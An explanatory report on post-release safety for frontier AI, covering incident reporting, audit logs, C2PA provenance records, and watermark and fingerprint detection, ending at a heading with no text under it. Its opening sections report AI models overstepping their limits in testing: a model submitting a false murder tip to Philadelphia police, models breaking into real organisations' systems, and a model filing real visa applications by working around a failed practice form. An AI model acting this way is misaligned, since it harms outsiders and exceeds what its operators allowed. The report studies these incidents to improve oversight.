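# Frontier AI safety after release: provenance, audit trails, privacy-preserving logs and incident reporting

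## Why testing before release is not enough

Post-release monitoring of AI, also called post-deployment monitoring, means watching AI systems in use, recording what they do, and reporting and learning from their failures. It supplements the tests companies run before launch. Aviation, medicine and finance have long had their own versions, which governments and AI companies are now adapting to frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) and to agents (AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser). The field includes marking content to show where it came from, verifying which system acted, keeping audit trails, protecting the people whose data end up in those trails, and reporting incidents.

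At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the US company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia Police Department website that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had the model "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms.

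The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic came across it on September 28, 72 days after the event, told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published an account on October 9. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

The police had the message in their tip records all along, but learned that a model had written it only when Anthropic told them. Working out what had happened took Anthropic's own logs, which tied the message to a model, a task and a set of instructions. Anthropic told the police and briefed the White House, but the police thought it took far too long. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company was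 also changing its training.

Four roles recur in cases like this. The developer trains the model and knows its versions and test history. The deployer uses it in a product or organisation and decides which tools and permissions it gets. The user gives it a task and sees the result. The regulator is a public body that has legal power over some or all of the others and can compare reports from many companies. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was developer, deployer and user at once. The police had none of the four roles. The system affected them as outsiders, who usually know least about what has reached them.

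### What "after release" means

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) notes that Haiku 4.5 was already on sale to businesses and developers when a test produced the tip. The failure therefore came after release, although the use was experimental.

Incident monitoring that starts at public launch misses some serious events, because a model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit. It restricts incident monitoring to systems in "production environments" and leaves out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and other tests before deployment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised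 real-world systems during testing* (2026), one of the models was an internal research model that the company did not intend for general release.

It makes more sense to define "after release" as starting when a system can affect people outside the organisation that runs it. Under this definition, an agent with a live internet connection counts as released even if it has never had a customer, while a model in a sealed test environment does not.

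Under this definition, a developer may cross the line without knowing it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions in the cybersecurity exercises described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. Record-keeping therefore has to start before release, during tests that everyone believes are isolated. The operator may also be someone other than the developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

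Internal use is harder to classify. An agent that sorts a company's files on a closed network affects only the staff. If the same agent writes code for a product, its work reaches outsiders when the product ships, perhaps months later. US agencies' October 2026 guidance avoids this problem for one class of event, the control incident, which it defines roughly as an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that such an event counts "whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected". That rule is sensible for learning from failures, but it does not settle when outsiders should be warned.

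The release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, happens at a clear moment, when the weights are uploaded. After that, the developer has no logs of what the copies do, cannot recall them, and cannot stop people from altering them or removing safeguards. Any monitoring falls to the companies that host or deploy the copies, and to outsiders who happen to notice something. Safety measures after release will therefore be limited for these models, which makes testing before the upload more important.

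### The argument for a post-release layer

The case for monitoring does not depend on developers testing badly. It would hold for careful developers too.

Sidhu and colleagues say that evaluations and red-teaming cover anticipated failures under controlled conditions, while real use brings emergent behaviour, attacks and purposes that nobody planned for. The Philadelphia instructions are a small example, because they covered purchases, accounts and personal data but not a form for murder witnesses.

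Even failures that testers can imagine may be too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 test tasks and sees no failures. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (statisticians call this the rule of three). The 100,000 clean tests therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 100,000. A system that handles 100 million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about 300 million clean tests.

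All this assumes that the test tasks are like a random sample of what people will ask for, that they run under the same conditions as real use, and that testers notice every failure. Anthropic's incidents suggest how unreliable these assumptions can be. Its first review found three break-ins in roughly 141,000 cybersecurity runs, or about two per 100,000. At that rate, a batch of 100,000 independent runs would contain no break-ins about one time in eight. In the UK institute's exercise, where internet access was deliberately switched on, the figure was nine in 43, or 21%. The two figures come from different tasks and partly different models, and they count different things, so their ratio means little. But a failure rate describes a model in a particular setting, and may not carry over to another. The results may also overstate what ordinary customers would see because, according to Anthropic,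 the models in these exercises ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions.

The system also changes after the tests. People use a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and the websites it visits, and a change to any of these produces a system that nobody has tested in exactly that form. In another case that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer writes that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours it disclosed "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the restriction when it should stop. A test in which every page loads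 would not reveal this behaviour.

Finally, no single party sees enough. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the activity until the company contacted them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic had the transcripts, but its first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A fourth break-in, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic was able to find the January break-in because it had kept records, but having them was not enough to find it sooner.

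Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop conclude in *Position*, a paper addressed to governments, that someone should combine information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

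### Does monitoring act too late?

Some harms cannot be undone. A false tip discovered after 72 days can still be corrected and apologised for, but little can be done if it takes 72 days to discover that an agent has wiped a hospital's only copy of its records or helped someone make a weapon. Counting incidents is not a safety measure for harms that are unacceptable even once.

Monitoring can't replace testing, because it may find a harm too late to prevent it. For the worst harms, the main defences have to come earlier, in tests, limits on access and sometimes a decision not to release. Lateness is a weaker objection to using monitoring alongside testing, partly because some monitoring works before the harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of checks: fast classifiers screen a system's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews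 of pooled logs look for patterns that both missed. A check that runs before an agent's action takes effect can block it. Late discovery can also prevent the next event. The visa applications came in May and again in August, so a review that caught the first batch in June might have prevented the second.

The reliability of live monitoring is an empirical question, and Anthropic's own conduct suggests caution. After its monitoring missed the form submissions, Anthropic cut off internet access before it began validating the monitors.

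### Hashes, signatures, metadata and logs

Most of the technical methods rest on a few basic ideas. One is the hash, a short value that a program computes from data and that changes if the data change at all. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any input, from one word to a feature film, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different-looking hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two inputs with the same one. Someone who stored a file's hash in July can therefore check in October that the file is the same. However, a person who can replace both the file and the stored hash can hide a change. The check also doesn't show who made the file or whether its contents are true.

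A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a document. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, one kept secret and the other published. To sign a document, the signer's software computes the document's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the document and the key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved the document. Identifying the holder requires someone trustworthy to vouch for the link between the key and a name, and a thief with the secret key can sign as well as its owner can. If Anthropic's agent had signed its web requests and the police website had checked signatures, the department could have traced the tip that night, though the signature would not have shown that the tip was false.

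Metadata are data about other data. For a photograph, they might include the time, the camera and the editing software. For a message on a web form, they might include the time of arrival and the sender's network address, and for a model's answer, the model's version. Metadata are often more useful to an investigator than the content because they let two parties match their records of the same event. But many programs strip metadata when they copy or convert a file, and anyone with the right software can easily enter a false date. A signature that covers both the metadata and the content reveals such changes, though it cannot restore removed metadata.

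A log is a list of events that software records as they happen, normally with the time of each. For an agent filling in forms, a useful log would hold the model version, the instructions, each page the agent opened, each action it took, the exact text it submitted and the website's response. For the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic had its test logs, and the police found the submission in the website's tip records once they knew to look. A log contains only what its designers chose to record. Whoever controls it can usually edit it, so auditors want tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable. A log detailed enough to explain a failure will often hold private information about the people who used the system.

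Provenance, logs and incident reporting depend on one another. An investigator needs both a record of what happened and proof of which system did it, because either is of little use alone. The definition of an incident determines which of millions of log entries anyone reports. Without preserved records, investigators have only the company's word for what happened, and companies will write less candid reports if they expect each one to be used in a lawsuit. Lessons can be pooled across companies only if reports describe similar events in similar terms. Privacy constrains all of this, because the details investigators most want are often the ones users least want to share. The US guidance of October 2026 reflects some of these links. Hoefer lists among its requests preserved evidence, tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what agents did, root-cause analysis and after-action reports, and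 each of the later items draws on the earlier ones.

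## Signed records of where content came from

Provenance is evidence of where a piece of content came from and how people or software have changed it since. The Philadelphia police had no such evidence for the murder tip, which reached them as plain text in a web form. Pictures, video and sound have a more developed system, in which cameras and programs attach a signed history to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main standard and calls these signed histories Content Credentials.

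### Provenance and truth

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street in 2024, and two years later somebody posts it with a caption saying the flood happened last night. The picture's provenance record may correctly show which camera took it, when, and that it wasn't edited, but the signature doesn't cover the caption, which is part of the post rather than the file. A reader who checked the date in the record could catch the lie, but one who saw only a "verified" badge would probably find it more convincing.

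Suppose somebody generates an image of a flooded street and posts it as an AI image, with a signed record that matches. Its provenance is as good as the photograph's, and the post misleads nobody even though the flood never happened. An AI detector estimates from the pixels whether a model made a picture, so a detector that worked perfectly would flag this honest post and pass the dishonest post of the photograph.

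*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true". How far to trust the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. The BBC ran into this problem in March 2024, when it began attaching Content Credentials to news media that it had verified. One featured video, about gang violence in Haiti, had a recycled soundtrack of gunfire, and the BBC muted the passage and issued a correction.

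People use "authenticity" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) use it to mean that content truthfully represents real events. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines it as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered. Under C2PA's definition, both flood pictures could count as authentic.

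A signature does not by itself show who made the content. The signer is usually a company's device or program, so a certificate on a photograph may identify the make of camera but not the person who held it. C2PA identifies people only through optional identity assertions, which are no more reliable than the identity scheme the creator picks.

### One photograph from camera to viewer

If the flood photograph is instead taken with a camera that supports the standard, the camera's software writes several assertions, C2PA's term for statements about a file. One describes the camera, another holds a thumbnail, and another records that the camera created the picture. Another holds a hash of the picture, which ties the record to that particular file. C2PA calls this a hard binding.

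The software then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in a document called a claim, and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file. This single signature is enough to detect changes to the image or any assertion. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the binding. If they change the binding as well, it no longer matches the hash in the claim, and if they change the claim, the signature fails.

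The manifest also carries a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper that it uses X.509 certificates, the kind web browsers check, because it preferred existing standards to new ones. It also publishes a trust list of authorities whose certificates it accepts. An outside timestamp authority can also sign the time, so readers can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

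Next, the photographer crops and brightens the picture in an editing program. The program keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, signed with the editing company's key, which records the edits, holds a hash of the new picture and refers to the first. A picture editor at a magazine then uses a generative tool to extend the sky for a cover, and the tool adds a third manifest recording that a model generated part of the image.

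A reader's validator, the program that checks manifests, starts with the newest one. It verifies the signature, follows the certificate to the trust list, recomputes the hashes and displays the history of a camera capture, some edits and an AI addition. Only the newest binding can match the reader's file. The camera's hash covers pixels that the crop removed, so without the original photograph the reader has to rely on the editing program to have checked the first manifest and recorded its own changes accurately. Version 2.5 of the specification, released in October 2026, keeps this structure.

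A hash mismatch proves that the file has changed since it was last signed, but not who changed it or why. An app that shrinks a picture but leaves the manifest in place causes the same mismatch as a forger. An unrecognised certificate may also have a harmless cause. As of mid-2026, no dedicated camera had been certified under C2PA's conformance programme, so a genuine photograph from such a camera could fail a strict check.

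A missing manifest is very weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most genuine pictures never had one and C2PA does not protect against its complete removal. Suppose 5% of genuine pictures reach viewers with a valid manifest and no fakes do. A missing manifest then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by only 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%. It would be strong evidence only if nearly all genuine pictures kept their manifests.

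Even a complete and valid history can mislead people if a platform summarises it badly. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. If someone made a trivial AI edit to the flood photograph, a site that displayed only the word "AI" would cast doubt on a real flood. Young and colleagues suggest showing which part of the picture was edited.

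### The independent security analysis

In April 2026, researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency published an analysis of C2PA (Golaszewski and colleagues). They judged it against five goals and found all five unmet. C2PA claims two of the goals: validators should detect changes to the credentials and to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three that they consider essential. The device that makes a manifest and the validator should agree on the timestamp, different validators should reach the same verdict, and validators should detect a change anywhere in the file.

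The timestamp finding came from formal methods, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically, together with an attacker who can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the underlying cryptography. Software then looks for every essentially different way the protocol could run. Here the researchers checked for agreement, which means that whenever a validator accepts a manifest with certain values, some device did produce it with those values. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's announcement of a talk on the work, reports that agreement held for the assertions but not for the trusted timestamp. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators may accept conflicting times for the same picture.

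The researchers' most damaging finding is that C2PA does not require validators to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, as issuers can do when a key is compromised. In 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, one of Adobe's validators still reported the signature as valid while another company's validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

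C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators would reveal much less by downloading whole lists of revoked certificates, but the specification forbids that method.

Two other weaknesses affect ordinary users. The specification lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone left out the location, so the researchers could change where a picture appeared to come from without a validator detecting it. Credentials can also stop working. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. This is a problem for election records, which US law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

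The February announcement had credited C2PA with making its assertions tamper-evident. The April verdict, that all five goals are unmet, is harsher largely because validators accept compromised keys, which undermines every other guarantee. An attacker without such a key still cannot change the signed assertions unnoticed.

The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism and legal evidence. That advice seems right for courts, where the date itself may be in dispute and the other side has a strong reason to attack the record. Newsrooms could reasonably treat a valid manifest as one clue among several if they also check the source.

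C2PA does not appear to have answered the analysis point by point. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA said version 2.3 had stronger validation and tamper detection. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which Adobe founded to promote the standard, says the conformance programme ensures that products "behave consistently and predictably". The Nikon example contradicts this, since both validators had passed the programme. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certifies products without a technical review.

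Better rules for validators would not help if the camera itself is compromised. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that an attacker who takes full control of an Android phone can make its protected hardware sign fabricated images. The attacker doesn't need to extract the key, because the hardware signs whatever the compromised software sends it. Google acknowledged the vulnerability but declined to fix it, saying that a real fix would require an impractical redesign of the operating system. Young and colleagues argue that, for cameras that work offline, nobody can have high confidence in records from a conventional device, and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into the capture process.

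### What platforms do with the records

Most people see pictures on social media, so a record that is lost on upload is of little use to them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a fake video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. None preserved the manifest, and only one told users that the video was not real.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a larger test on September 21, 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and looked for automatic AI labels 24 hours later. Fifteen of the files carried signals that standard tools could detect. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). The last column below is a count from their results and covers only files from tools whose output carried a verifiable C2PA manifest.

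| Platform | All uploads labelled | Uploads with a C2PA manifest labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| X | 7 of 17 | 7 of 11 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| Total | 36 of 59 | 28 of 38 |

Platforms labelled 74% of the uploads with manifests and 38% of the others, so signing seems to help. Some of the files with manifests also had invisible watermarks embedded in the content itself, which may account for part of the difference. Instagram labelled every signed file, though the sample was small. TikTok labelled neither of the files from OpenAI's tools, although it lists C2PA metadata as one of its detection methods and had joined C2PA's steering committee in July.

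Labelling may be improving. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a test by the publication Indicator earlier in 2026, in which Instagram labelled 14% of AI uploads. In a September test, it labelled 82%. But the two tests used different files, and the September test used one account on one day.

A label also gives much less information than a record of the file's history. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently added signed data recording its own AI labels. Someone who saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another usually passes on no record of the camera or edits. Both tests used AI-made files, so there is less evidence about what happens to a genuine photograph's history.

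Platforms label the posts that users encounter less reliably than the test uploads. Among posts found by searching for subjects such as war and floods, Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fabricated content that could pass for real, and only 14 had a platform label. The people who posted the other 29 may have removed the signals first. Labels can also be hard to find. In a wider sample, only 60% of Instagram's labels were visible without opening the post's description.

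### How medicines keep their records

Makers and sellers of prescription medicines face a similar problem, since a package may pass through several companies and a counterfeiter can enter at any point. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 therefore places legal duties on every company that handles the package commercially. Manufacturers must put a product code, a unique serial number, a lot number and an expiry date on each package. Any manufacturer, repackager or wholesaler that sells the package must give the buyer the transaction data, and the buyer may not accept the package without it. Companies may trade only with authorised partners and must keep the records for six years. A company that finds that a product is illegitimate must notify the Food and Drug Administration and its immediate trading partners within 24 hours.

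A missing record is much more significant for a box of pills than for a photograph. A pharmacy has a legal reason to refuse a box that comes without transaction data. C2PA is voluntary, and its rules don't prohibit platforms from discarding manifests. The closest equivalent for media would be to require platforms to keep any manifest they receive and let users download it. Young and colleagues recommend a version of this as good practice.

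The comparison with medicines has limits. Medicines move among licensed companies, and two boxes with the same serial number are a warning sign. Anyone can post a picture, and a popular photograph may have a million legitimate copies. The law was also slow to take effect. Congress set November 2023, ten years after passing the act, as the date for electronic tracing of individual packages. The regulator then gave companies extra time, and small pharmacies got until at least November 2026.

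### The people behind the picture

A photograph's signed history can help identify the photographer, who may be the person most at risk. The record can include the time, place and device, and an authority that obtains several pictures signed with the same certificate can infer that they came from the same camera. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech. Medicine transaction records, by contrast, contain no patients' names because tracing ends at the pharmacy.

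A thumbnail stored in a manifest can reveal what was edited out of an image, and this danger is easy to overlook. A photographer might blur a witness's face before publishing, while the camera's original manifest, still embedded in the file, holds a small picture of the unblurred face. The specification allows an editor to redact the assertion containing that thumbnail from the history. The new claim must then declare the redaction, so readers know that someone removed something but cannot see what it was. Redaction has to happen before publication, because nobody can remove data from copies that other people have already saved.

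Redaction can conflict with security. The Pixel left part of its files out of the hash so that people could delete their location later, but this also let the researchers insert a false one. Golaszewski and colleagues instead propose additional signatures that would let someone remove the location without leaving it open to undetected changes.

Pseudonymous signing lets people sign content without revealing their identity. Google's recent Pixel phones use a new key and certificate for each photograph, so a stranger cannot link two pictures through their certificates. This also makes misuse harder to contain, because revoking one certificate does not revoke the others that a compromised phone has already used. Group signatures are another option, and prove that some member of a group signed without revealing which one. A news agency could use them to show that one of its photographers signed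 a picture, though it would have to decide whether anyone should be able to identify the signer after a forgery.

For a photographer whose source is in danger, the safest option with current tools is probably to remove the camera's record and have the newspaper sign the published picture. Readers then have to rely on the newspaper's reputation instead of evidence from the camera. Photographers without a newspaper to sign their pictures have a harder choice. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) warns that platforms may come to rank unsigned content lower or hide it, which would penalise people who leave out the record for their own safety.

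## Watermarks, fingerprints and the duty to mark AI content

A screenshot of a signed photograph loses the manifest. Watermarks and fingerprints avoid this problem because they rely on the content itself. A watermark is a signal that software adds to the content, such as a faint pattern in the pixels, for a matching detector to find later. A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the content and stores in a registry, so that someone who finds a copy can look up the original. Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged, so an archive can fingerprint pictures it published years ago, whereas it has to add a watermark before publication.

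Visible labels and classifiers also differ from watermarks. A visible label is a notice for people, such as the word "AI" in the corner of a video. A classifier estimates whether content is AI-generated from traces the model left unintentionally, so it needs no help from the developer but can be wrong. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union and observes that public debate sometimes groups these methods together as "AI watermarking". In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible label from AI content but kept the invisible watermark, according to *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (Bonk, 2026).

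### Hiding a signal in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) showed how to hide a signal in these draws. Before each draw, the program hashes the previous token, usually with a secret key, and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step and both contain sensible words, so a reader notices nothing, but the finished text has more green tokens than chance would produce.

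The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *γ* the share of the vocabulary on the green list and *g* the number of green tokens found, unmarked text should have about *γT* green tokens, give or take a standard deviation of √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)). The detector therefore computes

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)),

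which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. Take a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, in which the detector finds 140 green tokens. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so *z* is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A fair coin tossed 200 times would come up heads 140 times or more less than once in 100 million attempts.

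Short texts give much weaker evidence. If 70% of the tokens are green, as in this example, *z* grows with the square root of the text's length. A 20-token message with 14 green tokens has a *z* of only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked messages of that length would score at least as high by chance.

Editing has a similar effect. If a rewrite turns half of the 200 positions back into coin tosses, the expected green count falls from 140 to 120 and *z* falls to 2.8. Each list depends on the token before it, so changing one word can affect two positions, and an editor might cause this drop by replacing only a quarter of the words.

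The watermark's strength also depends on how much choice the model has. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so a small bonus for green tokens has almost no effect. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan note in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that code usually leaves less choice than a story, so the same system puts a weaker watermark on its code. A stronger bonus would make detection easier but would also lead the model to choose worse words.

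### Image watermarks and SynthID

Many recent image watermarks use two neural networks. An encoder changes the pixels slightly to carry a message of, say, 256 bits. During training, software damages the marked picture by compressing, cropping or blurring it, and a decoder tries to read the message from what is left. The networks are trained together so that people can't see the encoder's changes and the message survives the damage.

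The statistics are the same as for text. An unmarked picture decodes to bits that look random, so about 128 of the 256 will match any particular message by chance. If a detector requires at least 167 matches, which corresponds to a *z* of 4.9, an unmarked picture should pass less than once in a million tries.

Google DeepMind's SynthID is now the most widely shared system of this kind. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. In early October 2026 Google opened a detector for images, video and audio to anyone who signs in. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). InfoQ (2026) also lists the voice company ElevenLabs among the adopters, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero,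 2026) reports that the detector will cover Apple's models "soon". Google's count of marked images and videos rose from 100 billion in May to 180 billion (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

OpenAI uses both SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests. InfoQ quotes the company as saying that a manifest holds more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. *Finally uniform AI labeling?*, from heise online, explains that a watermark can also lead back to a lost manifest if its message contains an identifier.

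The detector's results are easy to misread. "Watermark detected" means that a model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, so a real photograph with an AI-retouched sky could get the same result as an entirely AI-generated image. "Watermark not detected" could mean that a person made the file, that a model from a company outside the scheme made it, that the file predates the scheme, or that heavy editing removed the watermark. A notice on the portal says that it "is not a general AI detector".

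Rijo found no accuracy figures for the portal. DeepMind reported in an October 2025 paper that a variant of the image watermark for outside partners caught 99.72% of marked pictures under the worst alterations tested and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method caught 83.37%. These are Google's own tests of a different version, so they are better evidence of what the technique can do than of how often the public portal is right.

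### Why most of a detector's flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform scans 1,000,000 files made by people and 10,000 made by AI. Its detector catches 90% of the AI files and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. Those rates sound good, but the detector would flag 9,000 AI files and 10,000 human files, so only 47% of its flags would be correct. If the platform suspended every account behind a flagged file, it would mostly be suspending innocent people.

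Human files outnumber AI files by 100 to one here, so the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. If every AI file carried a watermark, DeepMind's figures imply that the detector would flag 9,972 AI files and 1,000 human ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. If only half carried one, 83% of the flags would be right, but the detector would miss more than half of the AI files.

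The main advantage of a watermark over a classifier is that its designer chooses the signal, and so can calculate how often it would appear by chance and set the detection threshold accordingly. A classifier relies on patterns that also appear in some people's work, and its error rates can change whenever a developer releases a new model. Susser and colleagues add that developers are trying to make their models' output look like human work, which works against classifiers.

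They also think watermarks are better suited to measuring how much AI content a platform carries than to judging single files, much as health officials test sewage to follow a disease through a city. The example above supports this. The platform flagged 19,000 of its 1,010,000 files, or 1.88%. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.89, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, gives 0.99%, the true share of AI files. A detector that is wrong about most of the files it flags can therefore still measure the total well if its error rates are known. With watermarks, though, the total leaves out everything from systems that don't mark their output.

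### The October 2026 benchmark

In the C2PA standard, a "soft binding" is a watermark or fingerprint that can be used to find a file's manifest after a platform has stripped the manifest from the file. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested how often openly available methods find the right manifest and how often they attach somebody else's. Attaching the wrong manifest is a serious error because it gives a picture a false history.

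The watermark tests used 85 images, 46 audio clips and six video clips, marked with 39 configurations of 12 methods. The marked files then went through 32 routine changes, such as compression, resizing and cropping. The fingerprint tests covered 35 methods and 79 changes, some much harsher, including rotations, screenshots and pasted captions. The image registry held 98,985 pictures. Each fingerprint's matching threshold was set on one group of unregistered files and checked on another.

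Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta, gave the best balance for images. At the preferred setting, 98.8% of its bits survived ordinary JPEG compression. Every image passed when the detector knew which message to expect, but the detector recovered all 256 bits in only 32% of them. At this strength, Pixel Seal is therefore much better at confirming a suspected match than at reading an unknown serial number. Large crops were harder to withstand, and two of the other leading watermarks did no better than chance when only the middle quarter of the picture remained.

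The detector for TrustMark, another open-source watermark, checked four versions of each unmarked image and reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the TrustMark variant. TrustMark uses an error-correcting code to repair damaged messages, and the code sometimes turns random bits into a valid message. When the team compared the same readings with the expected message, they found no false matches. With only 85 images, that result alone can't rule out a false-match rate of up to about 4%.

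DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, was the best fingerprinting method that a company could freely use. It identified 65.0% of altered copies at a threshold meant to allow one false match per 10 million comparisons. PDQ, a simpler fingerprint that companies already use to share lists of known images, identified 49.5% and failed completely on a crop that kept 70% of the image's width and height.

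Even one false match per 10 million comparisons can be too many. The expected number of false matches per search is *Np*, where *N* is the size of the registry and *p* is the chance of a false match per comparison. At that rate, *Np* is about 0.01 for the benchmark's registry but 1 for a registry of 10 million pictures, so a search for an unregistered picture would return one wrong record on average. Near-copies make false matches harder to avoid. When the team counted recoloured versions of a product photograph as different pictures, no method detected more than 24% of altered copies while keeping false matches to the 1% target.

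The team also ran one watermark and one fingerprint on the same altered copies in each medium.

| Medium | Watermark worked | Fingerprint worked | At least one worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 62% | 92% |

For images and audio, using both methods helps a little, because each catches some copies that the other misses. The video watermark had an easier test than the image and audio watermarks, because its detector only had to confirm an expected message, while theirs had to recover the exact message. Detectors recovered the audio watermark's exact message from 98% of clips after ordinary MP3 compression, but in only 24% of cases once the changes included short excerpts, background noise and shifts in pitch.

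Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. For 62% of images, the ISCC code, an international standard fingerprint, no longer matched the original's after a watermark was added. A publisher that uses both should take the fingerprint after adding the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues work for a company that sells provenance software, though it developed none of the methods tested. They treat the video results as indicative because the samples were small.

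### When the signature and the watermark disagree

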